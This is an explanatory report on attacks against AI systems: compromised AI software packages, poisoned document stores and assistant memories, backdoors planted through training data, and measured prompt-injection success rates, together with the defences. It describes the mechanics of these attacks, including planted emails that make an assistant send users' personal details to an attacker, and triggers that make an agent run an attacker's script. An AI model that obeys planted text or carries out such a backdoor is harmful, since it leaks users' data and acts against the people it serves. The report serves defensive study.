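Flowise and Langflow let people build AI workflows by connecting blocks on a screen. One block might search a set of documents and the next might send the results to a model. Some blocks run code, and the server stores keys for the services the workflow uses. If a programming flaw lets an outsider submit code without logging in, the outsider can take over the server and steal its keys without sending the model a prompt.

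Attackers have already exploited similar weaknesses in other AI infrastructure. Aqua Security describes TeamPCP as known for exploiting cloud services, including misconfigured dashboards (control pages) for Ray, software that spreads AI computing jobs across many machines.

Oligo Security's *New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0* (2026) goes further and attributes a whole 2025 campaign against Ray to the group. ramimac calls this misleading, because shared servers and methods don't prove that the same people were responsible. Whoever was responsible, a company running Ray or Langflow should keep the control page off the public internet, require a login and install security updates promptly.

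### What the safeguards would have stopped

#### Pinned versions and waiting periods

Pinning means telling the installer to use an exact version of a package. A lock file does this for every package in a project. Safer lock files also record a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change. A project that installed from an existing lock file on 24 March would not have received the malicious LiteLLM versions. People who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, were safe because the image used pinned packages.

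FutureSearch found that 88% of the packages that depend on LiteLLM would have accepted a malicious version. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were taking the latest version automatically, assuming an average week. Using Trend Micro's figure of roughly 3.4 million downloads for a single day, the share would be closer to a third.

A lock file protects only the project that uses it. If the developers of an agent framework lock the version of LiteLLM for their own tests but publish a package that accepts any version, their users can still get the newest one.

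Version tags don't reliably pin a GitHub action to the same code, as the attack on Trivy showed. Aqua Security recommends using the full commit hash, which identifies the exact code and can't be moved. A hash would have protected projects that had already pinned a clean version of the Trivy action. GitHub's "Immutable" badge appeared beside the poisoned tags, so it didn't help users avoid them.

PyPI also recommends a waiting period, such as three days, before installing a new release. This would have blocked the malicious versions of both LiteLLM and Telnyx, which were online for less than four hours. But it works only if someone discovers the attack during the wait, and the LiteLLM malware was caught early because it had a bug. A waiting period also delays security fixes unless the project makes an exception for them.

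A check based on dates could easily have missed the changes to the Trivy tags. The attackers copied the original author, date and description onto each altered version, so code they had written that week appeared to be years old.

#### Signatures

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. GitHub had signed the original versions of the Trivy action when maintainers merged them through its website, but the attackers' replacements were unsigned. A pipeline set up to require GitHub's signature could have rejected them.

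LiteLLM has signed its Docker images since the attack. The signatures would stop an intruder who can replace an image but doesn't have the signing key, though not one who has stolen the key or who adds malicious code to the project before the maintainers sign the image.

#### Trusted publishing and provenance

FutureSearch argues that trusted publishing, which Cline and Nx adopted after their own incidents, would have prevented the LiteLLM attack, and that is probably right for the attack as it happened. But the altered Trivy was running inside LiteLLM's pipeline, so if the security scan shared a job with the publishing step, the malware might have obtained a short-lived credential and used it at once. LiteLLM's new pipeline has isolated environments and separates releases more safely.

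The malicious Nx and Cline releases lacked a provenance record, which is a signed record of the build. The malicious LiteLLM versions had no matching release on GitHub, so an installer that required a valid provenance record would have refused them.

Provenance checks wouldn't have stopped some of TeamPCP's later attacks. ramimac explains that the group ran its code inside projects' release pipelines, partly by poisoning the cache, as in the Cline attack. The build system then produced genuine provenance records for the malicious packages. These records correctly identified the workflow that built the packages, but the attackers had already changed what it was building.

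## How are document stores and assistants' memories poisoned?

An attacker poisons a document store by planting text that the assistant will later retrieve and use. Memory poisoning works similarly, except that the assistant itself usually saves the text after reading it in an email or on a web page. The text doesn't have to contain an instruction, since a false account number can be enough to misdirect a payment.

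### How retrieval chooses a passage

Suppose an employee asks the company assistant which bank account to use for a supplier's invoices. The search that follows has four steps, the first two of which happen in advance:

1. Software cuts each stored document into passages, often a few hundred characters long.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
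3. When the question arrives, the software turns it into a vector too and scores each passage by its similarity to the question.
4. The software adds the highest-scoring passages, perhaps five of them, to the context window along with the question.

The score of a passage *T* for a question *Q* is

*S*(*Q*, *T*) = Sim(*f*(*Q*), *g*(*T*)),

where *f* and *g* are the programs that produce the two vectors (sometimes the same program) and Sim is a measure such as the cosine of the angle between them.

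This score doesn't depend on whether the passage is true or who wrote it. A large store also gives little protection, because the attacker's passage only has to rank among the top few results for one question.

### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

According to *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), an attack succeeds only if the system retrieves the poisoned passage and the passage then leads the model to the attacker's answer.

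Each passage had two parts. The first was the target question itself, since no other text is more similar to the question. The second was a false account of about 30 words. GPT-4 wrote it, and the researchers checked that a model reading it gave the wrong answer. This version of the attack required no access to the existing documents, the retrieval software or the model that would answer. A second version used the retrieval software's parameters to adjust the wording, but its success rates were similar.

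The tests used 100 factual questions from each of three public collections, with five poisoned passages per question. In a store of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, systems running PaLM 2 or GPT-4 gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The rate for the simpler version ranged from 88% to 99% across all three stores and eight models, and all of these models are now obsolete.

Attacks that met only one condition rarely succeeded. On the Wikipedia store, a passage that contained only the question always reached the context window but changed the answer 3% of the time. The system never retrieved text optimised to control the model's answer, and that attack succeeded 2% of the time. The false account without the question succeeded more often, but only 69% of the time, because the system retrieved only about half of those passages.

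The 97% figure mostly shows that a model will repeat a claim when all its sources agree. The researchers had planted five false passages and the system retrieved five, so the model usually received only false ones. The attack became less effective when the system retrieved more passages, and therefore some true ones.

### Tests on newer models

Later attacks work with a single poisoned passage per question, as in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). *Architecture Matters* (2026) explains that one of these attacks competes with true passages by describing the correct answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as current. An assistant that prefers recent information may be especially easy to mislead this way.

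*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested 15 attack scenarios on each of five models. Seven succeeded against GPT-5.3, eight against GPT-4o, nine against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 against Llama 4. With so few scenarios, only Llama 4's result is clearly different. The ranking also depends on the measure. Claude committed a safety violation in one scenario and GPT-5.3 in five, because Claude could acknowledge the planted content without giving harmful instructions based on it.

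Newer models can reject some false claims. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) planted a single false write-up in the knowledge base of AI agents that solve security challenges. The write-up changed the behaviour of agents built on Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini, though not in every challenge. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that the older Opus 4 had accepted. When an attack failed, the agent had often retrieved the write-up and reasoned that it was wrong.

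That should help least with a company's private information. A model may have learned enough about computer security to recognise a false claim about it, but it has no independent information about a supplier's bank account.

Laboratory results can also overstate or understate the danger to real systems. According to *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), most tests of prompt injection assume that the poisoned text is already in the context window. An earlier email worm opened its messages with ordinary company introductions to make retrieval more likely, but this tactic almost never worked in the paper's setting. The paper's improved attack did succeed with realistic retrieval.

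*Confundo* (2026) adds that real systems process documents before indexing them, whereas many experiments insert the attacker's passage whole. In the company's store, the software might split the supplier handbook between the supplier's name and the false account number, and neither half would do much harm. But an attacker who expects this can write text that still works after being split. Even recent experiments such as *ToxicRAG* (2026) use research document stores built from public datasets, so they can't show how often attackers succeed against companies.

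### False facts and hidden instructions

A poisoned passage can contain a false claim or an instruction to the model, and the two call for different defences. Zou and colleagues compared them by replacing the false claim with an instruction to give the attacker's answer. On the Wikipedia store, instructions succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 97% for false claims, partly because the system retrieved the instructions less often.

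A filter that looks for commands can catch planted instructions, but it will miss a false statement such as "the supplier changed banks in March" in a supplier handbook, which looks like any other business record. Zou and colleagues also tried a filter that measures perplexity, or how unlikely a text's wording is. It couldn't reliably separate poisoned passages from genuine ones, because GPT-4 had written the false text in fluent English.

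Teaching a model to separate instructions from data wouldn't solve this problem either, because the model is supposed to use the handbook as data, and the data is wrong. Wen and colleagues propose an agent that reads outside content in isolation and passes on only values in a fixed format. This keeps out most commands but not a false account number, which has the same format as a real one.

An instruction can do more, however, because a false fact causes harm only if the user or the workflow acts on it.

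### The open web and the Pravda network

A chatbot that searches the web uses a document store that anyone can add to. The best-known dispute about this concerns the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims the network had spread and sometimes cited its pages. NewsGuard took this as evidence that the network was successfully manipulating chatbots, which some researchers call "LLM grooming".

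Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed that reading later in 2025 in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their own tests, chatbots seldom repeated the claims and cited the network mainly on narrow subjects that reliable sites had covered little. The researchers attributed most of the citations to these "data voids" and found little evidence of grooming.

NewsGuard's test started from false claims that the network was known to have spread, which is a reasonable way to look for a weakness but shows little about ordinary questions. The data-void explanation fits how retrieval works, since a poor source can rank first if it has no competitors. But it doesn't rule out manipulation, because a propagandist could deliberately publish on subjects that others neglect. If data voids are the main cause, reliable reporting on those subjects should push the network's pages down the results.

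Material like this may also enter a model's training data, which is a separate route with its own evidence.

### How a memory outlasts the session

An assistant with a memory can save an attacker's text to it. The application then adds that text to the context window in later sessions, even if the user has deleted the email that contained it.

The text may also gain authority when it is saved as a memory. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, explain that applications often put memories in the system prompt. A note based on the supplier's email therefore returns under the most trusted role, although the email reached the model as outside content. Defences that examine tool results no longer apply to the note, and training a model to give priority to more trusted roles could even help the attacker.

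Das and colleagues cite demonstrations against Gemini that resemble Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT's memory. Such demonstrations revealed little about the method's reliability, which the benchmark was designed to measure.

#### The Trojan Hippo experiment

Das and colleagues built a simulated email assistant that could search, read and send messages. The attacker's only access was an email sent to the user. The attack had two stages:

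- In the first, the user asks the assistant to read the inbox, and the assistant saves the email's hidden instruction in its memory. It tells the assistant to wait until the user mentions a sensitive subject, such as tax or health.
- In the second, perhaps many sessions later, the user asks for help with that subject and includes personal details. The assistant retrieves the instruction and emails the user's message to the attacker.

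An attack counted as successful only if all the personal information in the user's message reached the attacker. A program wrote the emails by trial and error. In each round, a language model proposed eight variants, the program tried each on a copy of the assistant, and another model scored the results and suggested changes. The search stopped after a perfect score or 40 rounds. The researchers then tested the best email on new conversations and personal details.

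The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded when 100 harmless sessions separated the two stages.

| Type of memory | What the assistant keeps | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | Notes that it writes with a memory tool | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Extracted facts | Facts that another model draws from each exchange | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Searchable history | Passages from old conversations, retrieved by similarity | 85% | 80% | 70% |
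| Sliding window | As much recent conversation as fits in the context window | 100% | 60% | 35% |

The GPT-5 column probably understates the risk, because the researchers reused emails they had developed against GPT-5-mini. Adapting the attack to GPT-5 would have cost too much. Without a memory, the attack succeeded 5% of the time or less against every model.

Waiting longer didn't reliably weaken the attack. The results depended on the order of the harmless sessions. In 20 trials of the sliding window with different orders, 14 reached 100% and the rest were much lower. This variation is one reason to ignore small differences in the table. Another is that the paper describes each result as an average of 60 runs, yet every figure is a multiple of 5%, as one would expect from 20 runs.

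The attacker in the experiment also knew details of the assistant, including its system prompt and type of memory. Das and colleagues argue that an attacker could learn these by studying a public product and building a copy. But they tested models from Google and OpenAI inside their own assistant, without whatever protections those companies add to their products.

#### The travel-assistant demonstration

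In Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, the security company Forcepoint describes a memory attack that relies on a false fact. In the scenario, a travel assistant reads a web page with hidden text naming a fake emergency booking service and stores this as a fact. A month later, the user asks for help with a cancelled flight, and the assistant recommends the fake service.

Forcepoint's demonstration is a short Python program that uses fixed text patterns to extract the "memory" and keywords to retrieve it. It involves no language model, and the assistant stores the false fact because it is programmed to. The program makes the mechanism easy to follow, and Forcepoint calls it a concept. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* presents it as new research showing that memory poisoning can dupe agents, which is much more than it demonstrates.

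### Companies that plant recommendations

Businesses have already tried to influence assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were adding hidden instructions to "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary of the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future. Microsoft calls this "AI recommendation poisoning".

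Its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. One of the companies was a security vendor. The report's introduction gives the number of prompts as "over 50", while the detailed account gives it as 50. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a summary on its AI incident monitor, instead refers to more than 50 companies. The summary is labelled as AI-generated.

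These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked the buttons or how many assistants saved the instruction. Its example of a finance chief who signs a bad contract is fictional. Microsoft says success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The practice may well spread, because free tools let a website owner add such a button with little effort.

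The company's prompt reaches the assistant as the user's own message, just like text that a user copies from an attacker's website, so training a model to rank users above outside content doesn't help. The application is better placed to stop such prompts, for instance by showing the whole prompt and waiting for the user to send it.

### Safeguards and what they cost

#### Source labels and limits on memory

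Das and colleagues tested four ways to protect an assistant's memory. The table gives their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a searchable history. Usefulness is the average success rate across seven kinds of ordinary task.

| Safeguard | Attacks that succeeded | Usefulness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% | The assistant forgets most of its own earlier suggestions |
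| Save nothing after opening the inbox | 5% | 71% | It can't recall anything from those sessions |
| Limit each memory to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | It loses part of longer notes |
| Label sources and block sending | 0% | 71% | It can't read the inbox and send email in the same session |

The length limit is meant to separate the condition that triggers the attack from the instruction to send data. It had no effect with the explicit list, where attacks still succeeded 85% of the time because the search program found instructions short enough to fit.

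Source labels gave the strongest protection. Under this policy, a session becomes tainted once the assistant opens the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory, and it stays tainted until it ends. During a tainted session, the software blocks all tools that send data out and permanently labels everything the assistant saves as tainted. The planted instruction came from an email, so it has this label. Retrieving it taints the new session, and the software blocks the message to the attacker whatever the model decides.

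The guarantee fails if attacker-controlled text gets into a memory labelled as clean. The policy covers only outgoing data, so Forcepoint's travel assistant could still recommend the fake booking service. The policy also blocks harmless work. For example, if a user reads an email and dictates a reply, the assistant can't send it without a manual step.

An assistant that only answers questions loses little if it can't send email, but one that handles correspondence would lose its main function.

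Labels are useful for shared documents too, provided they record the original author. If the company's system records only that an employee saved the supplier handbook, it will treat an outsider's text as internal.

#### Review before storage

Faizan proposes checking each memory before the assistant saves it. The check adds points for an unknown source, an unfamiliar contact, wording that asks to be remembered, a conflict with an existing memory, or a sensitive subject such as bank details. The system could then reject a high-scoring memory or ask the user to confirm it.

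Unlike looking for commands, checking for conflicts can catch a plainly worded lie about a supplier the company already knows. But it will also stop many honest updates. When a supplier really has changed banks, the new details conflict with the existing record and concern a sensitive subject, so someone has to check with the supplier through a contact already on file. If the system asks for confirmation too often, users may start approving requests without reading them. Forcepoint gives no measurements of either problem.

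Defences that check retrieved documents can cause new errors. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without poisoning, and with and without a defence. Some defences stopped attacks on certain questions but caused the attacker's answer to appear on others. An overall attack success rate can hide these errors.

Their comparison also separates answers that endorse a false claim from those that merely mention it, a distinction that can change which defence looks best. Zou and colleagues had counted any answer containing the attacker's text as a success. When they checked GPT-4's answers by hand, the success rate on the Wikipedia store fell only from 97% to 92%, but the gap could be larger with newer models that quote a false claim to reject it.

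#### Expiry and deletion

Microsoft advises users to review their assistant's saved memories, delete any they don't recognise, and clear the memory periodically. This works best when the memories are stored as a list the user can read. With a searchable history, the user may have nothing to inspect. Even in a readable list, a false preference can look like something the user once said.

An expiry date limits how long a planted memory can do harm, even if nobody notices it. But the Trojan Hippo attack still worked after 100 sessions, and a sensitive subject could come up the day after the email arrives. A short limit also deletes the preferences and project details that make memory useful. Deleting memories from outside content quickly and keeping those the user has confirmed for longer would be more practical, but this again requires reliable source labels.

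Document stores need a different rule, because an old contract may still be in force. Automatically preferring the newest document would also help an attacker whose passage claims to replace an older answer. For facts such as bank details, the company can instead keep one approved record that only authorised staff can change and that they must keep up to date. The payment workflow would then use that record, whatever the assistant retrieves.

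## How much poisoned training data does it take to change a model?

In an experiment published in October 2025, 250 poisoned documents were enough to give a language model a simple backdoor that only made it write gibberish. Models of very different sizes needed about the same number. In a later experiment, a similar amount of poisoned text rarely got an agent to run an attacker's command, so how much is needed depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do.

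Poisoned training data is also harder to fix than a poisoned document store. A company can delete a false supplier handbook from the store, but a developer who finds poisoned training data may have to retrain the model.

### Where outsiders can reach the data

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, most of it from the public web. In post-training, developers use smaller sets of chosen examples to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

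#### Expired domains and Wikipedia

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an outsider could do it cheaply. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the images separately. If the owner of a listed domain lets it expire, an attacker can buy it and put different images at the same addresses.

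At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a popular dataset, or about 40,000 images. Researchers bought some expired domains that ten datasets linked to for images, served no images from them, and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate local test, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and the trained model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time.

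An attacker can poison the full copies of Wikipedia that developers train on, even though volunteers revert most vandalism quickly. Wikipedia makes these copies twice a month. The copying software goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before the software reaches it. The copy keeps the edit even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, though bans and editing limits would lower the figure in practice.

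#### Comments on web pages

An attacker can also post comments on other people's websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many such comments would reach a training set. They simulated the attack on stored web pages, using the filters from an open dataset called Dolma 3:

- 3.4% of the pages had a comment section.
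- 71.9% of the comments survived when software extracted the text of the page.
- 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for language and quality.

Multiplying the three gives 0.13% of all pages. To get 250 poisoned pages into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages chosen at random. If the attacker skipped pages without a comment section, about 6,300 comments would be enough.

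Both numbers are probably too low for a real attack. The simulation didn't include the websites' spam protection. The comments also averaged about 38 words, while the documents in the 250-document study were far longer, so 250 comments may not have the same effect. Paid advertisements didn't work because the crawler saves the page before they load.

#### Post-training data

Post-training data is usually private, but outsiders still write some of it. Developers hire contractors to produce examples, and some reuse public datasets. If a developer trains on users' ratings of answers, an attacker could submit dishonest ratings. In laboratory experiments, researchers have planted backdoors through both examples and preference ratings. In one case, about 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat chosen words as negative. It is less clear how easily an attacker could get such data into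 a real developer's collection.

### The 250-document study

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text.

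The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. They also trained the two smallest model sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

According to Anthropic's account of the study, each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary text. The trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, came next, followed by several hundred random tokens. A model trained on enough of these documents learns to follow the trigger with gibberish.

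To measure the effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end. They compared the continuations' perplexity, which is high when text is close to random. An increase of 50 was enough for the text to be visibly worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, and the models still wrote normally without it. With 100 documents, the attack didn't work reliably at any size.

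#### A fixed number and a shrinking share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. For a model with *P* parameters and 20*P* tokens of training text, their share of the data is

420,000 / 20*P* = 21,000 / *P*.

Earlier studies usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. The last column shows how many documents of the same length that would require.

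| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

In the experiment, the attacker did not need about 22 times as many poisoned documents for the largest model as for the smallest, which would have been necessary if success depended on the percentage of poisoned data. This may be because larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text.

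Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. Tests on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service gave similar results.

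Anthropic argues that the finding is less useful to attackers than it sounds, because their main difficulty is getting any text into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could add more poison by making that page longer. This is a reasonable point, although the study's tests suggest that a model learns a backdoor better when the poison appears in many separate training steps.

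### From gibberish to harmful actions

The study has three major limitations. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and does limited harm. The largest model, at 13 billion parameters, was far smaller than the leading commercial models. The researchers also didn't post-train their pretrained models, and doing so might have weakened the backdoor. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

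Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the data poisoned, and then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that script at any time without modifying the model again.

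The researchers tried two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. This trigger would appear on that company's own computers during normal work, so the attacker would not need to do anything after training. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the final agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries.

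| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path with the company's name | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare punctuation | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Counting the backdoor as successful if it works in any of 32 tries makes sense for an agent that encounters the trigger all day, but the success rate for a single try is lower.

The wording of the poison also mattered. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant ran the command. Others, such as notes on software changes, stated in ordinary prose that the command belongs with the trigger. With the file-path trigger, the largest model's rate was 92.7% for the prose and only 3.2% for the conversations. The prose is also harder to filter, since it looks much more like normal web text.

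Reaching these rates took about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and the punctuation trigger, the largest agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, again counting any success in 32 tries. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' study, yet they rarely produced the harmful action here. The 1.4% comes from a single training run. The file-path trigger might have worked much better, but the researchers didn't report its results with this few documents.

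### Whether later training removes the poison

Hu and colleagues found that clean post-training had almost no effect on the file-path backdoor. Its success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after the first stage of post-training and 92.7% after the last. The backdoor also persisted better in larger models.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite for a different kind of poison. Their poisoned examples favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and used no trigger. Before post-training, poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the preference for the favoured company by about 19 percentage points in models of every size. After post-training, the effect was 7.4 points in the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, and 2.6 points in the largest, with 1.3 billion.

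The lack of a trigger may explain the difference. Ordinary post-training examples can correct a model's answers to ordinary questions, but they are unlikely to contain a secret trigger, so they are unlikely to change how the model responds to one. The two experiments also used different training recipes and measures of success. All of the models were small, and neither result shows what would happen in a leading commercial model.

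Further pretraining on clean text may weaken a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching test, it did so slowly over at least 1,700 more steps, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. A developer therefore can't assume that normal training will undo the effects of poisoned data.

### Whether it has happened

None of these studies identifies a deployed model harmed by deliberate training-data poisoning. Carlini and colleagues checked two image datasets for signs of the expired-domain attack, looking for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. The one match belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. The dispute over the Pravda network mostly concerns pages that chatbots found by searching, and doesn't settle whether those pages changed any model during training.

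This is weak evidence that attacks are rare. The search covered one method and two datasets, and it ended by 2023. A backdoor also stays hidden until somebody uses the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer running those tests would not have noticed the poisoning. Most developers of leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check it. If a backdoored agent did run a strange command, its owner might well blame a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake. The lack of reports is also consistent with few people having tried.

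### Filtering and records of origin

Even an imperfect filter makes an attack harder. If it removes a share *r* of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to publish 250/(1 − *r*), which is 2,500 if the filter catches 90% and 25,000 if it catches 99%. Filtering helps most where publishing is slow or expensive, and least where a program can post comments automatically.

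Current filters don't seem to detect poison specifically. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 5.5% of the pages with poisoned comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their original comments, a difference the researchers didn't consider significant. The filters removed most of the poison only because they remove most pages with comments.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In another of Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting preserved about two-thirds of the false claims but removed gibberish poison, so it might have stopped the attack in the 250-document study.

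Records of where data came from can stop some attacks more directly. For image lists, Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a hash of each image, so that the downloading software can reject a file that has changed. Six datasets adopted this. The check defeats the expired-domain attack, but it also rejects images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those were identical to the originals. A hash also can't help if the image was already poisoned when the dataset's maintainers listed it.

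Wikipedia could delay releasing each copy to give volunteers time to revert bad edits. Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught in time from 50% to 90%. For the wider web, Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, or removing comments before training. They haven't tested either measure, and both would discard useful discussions.

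### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

A company that downloads an open model usually can't see the training data, so it has to examine the model itself. In February, Microsoft (2026) announced research towards a scanner for such models. The scanner has the model generate text freely because the model may reproduce some of the poisoned examples it has memorised, including the trigger.

That approach may fail if the trigger is a subject rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor. The paper didn't test the full scanner, but the later steps can't find a trigger that the model never produces.

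Another way to look for a backdoor is to read the model's weights without running it. In tests on two small models, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the backdoors were designed to evade the method, its top candidate was no longer the trigger, although traces remained in the weights. An attacker who knows how a scanner works can therefore design a backdoor to evade it, just as attackers can adapt to prompt-injection filters.

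Other tools need information that a defender may not have. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found features inside models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that separate prompts containing a trigger from normal ones almost perfectly. Switching off some of these features suppressed the backdoor. But the trigger was already known, so the method is better suited to studying or disabling a known backdoor than to finding an unknown one.

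Some poisoning works without a trigger. For example, a coding model might learn to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that searching for a trigger can't work in such cases, and that an existing scanner called BAIT missed poisoned coding models and flagged clean ones. The paper proposes looking for vulnerabilities in the code the model writes instead.

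*ToxScreen* (2026) provides a shared set of poisoned models for comparing detection methods when the defender has a model's weights but not its training data. Some of these models get unusual scores on truthfulness tests or become easier to jailbreak in general, which could alert an auditor. Hu and colleagues' agents showed no such signs on tests of general ability, so normal scores don't rule out poisoning.

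## How often do prompt injections succeed against current models and filters?

The best commercial models now resist nearly all single attempts at prompt injection, but attackers who can keep trying succeed much more often. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, which TechFeed reported in August 2026, indirect injections succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 61.4% across seven models for attacks revised for each target. Success rates depend heavily on the test setup.

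### How a test works

AgentDojo, a public benchmark, simulates services that an office agent might use, such as email, a calendar, Slack and travel booking. Each test pairs a user task with an injection task, which is what the attacker wants the agent to do. In one pair, the user asks who is attending an event, and the attacker wants the agent to email a stranger. The test has four steps:

1. The test software plants the attacker's text in the calendar entry for the event.
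2. The agent receives the user's question, opens the entry and works until it finishes or gives up.
3. A program checks whether the agent sent the email.
4. Another check shows whether the agent completed the user's task.

Researchers also run the user tasks without an attack to see how well the agent normally works. *PIPETTE* calls the share of tasks completed in these clean runs "benign utility" and the share completed during attacks "utility under attack". Researchers can use the two scores to identify agents that block attacks only by abandoning the user's tasks.

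AgentDojo includes a set of fixed attacks, one of which is a template that presents the attacker's request as an important instruction. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that this template succeeded 35% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B, 30% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and never against GPT-5 Mini. These scores are now mainly of historical interest.

Benchmarks like this mostly cover attacks that begin and end in one session. None of the benchmarks Chu surveyed tested attacks that last across sessions, but Das and colleagues' Trojan Hippo Bench does.

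### Why one percentage can mislead

There are at least eight published success rates for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Three of the rates in the table come from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Three more come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last two come from Anthropic's own tests of browser agents.

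| What the test measured | Result for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Competition: share of all attempts that succeeded | 0.5% |
| Competition: share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded | 35% |
| Replay of successful attacks collected from all the models | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark: one strong attempt | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan benchmark: 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan benchmark: 100 attempts | 63% |
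| Browser attacks, model alone | 8.0% |
| Browser attacks, with Anthropic's improved safeguards | 1.4% |

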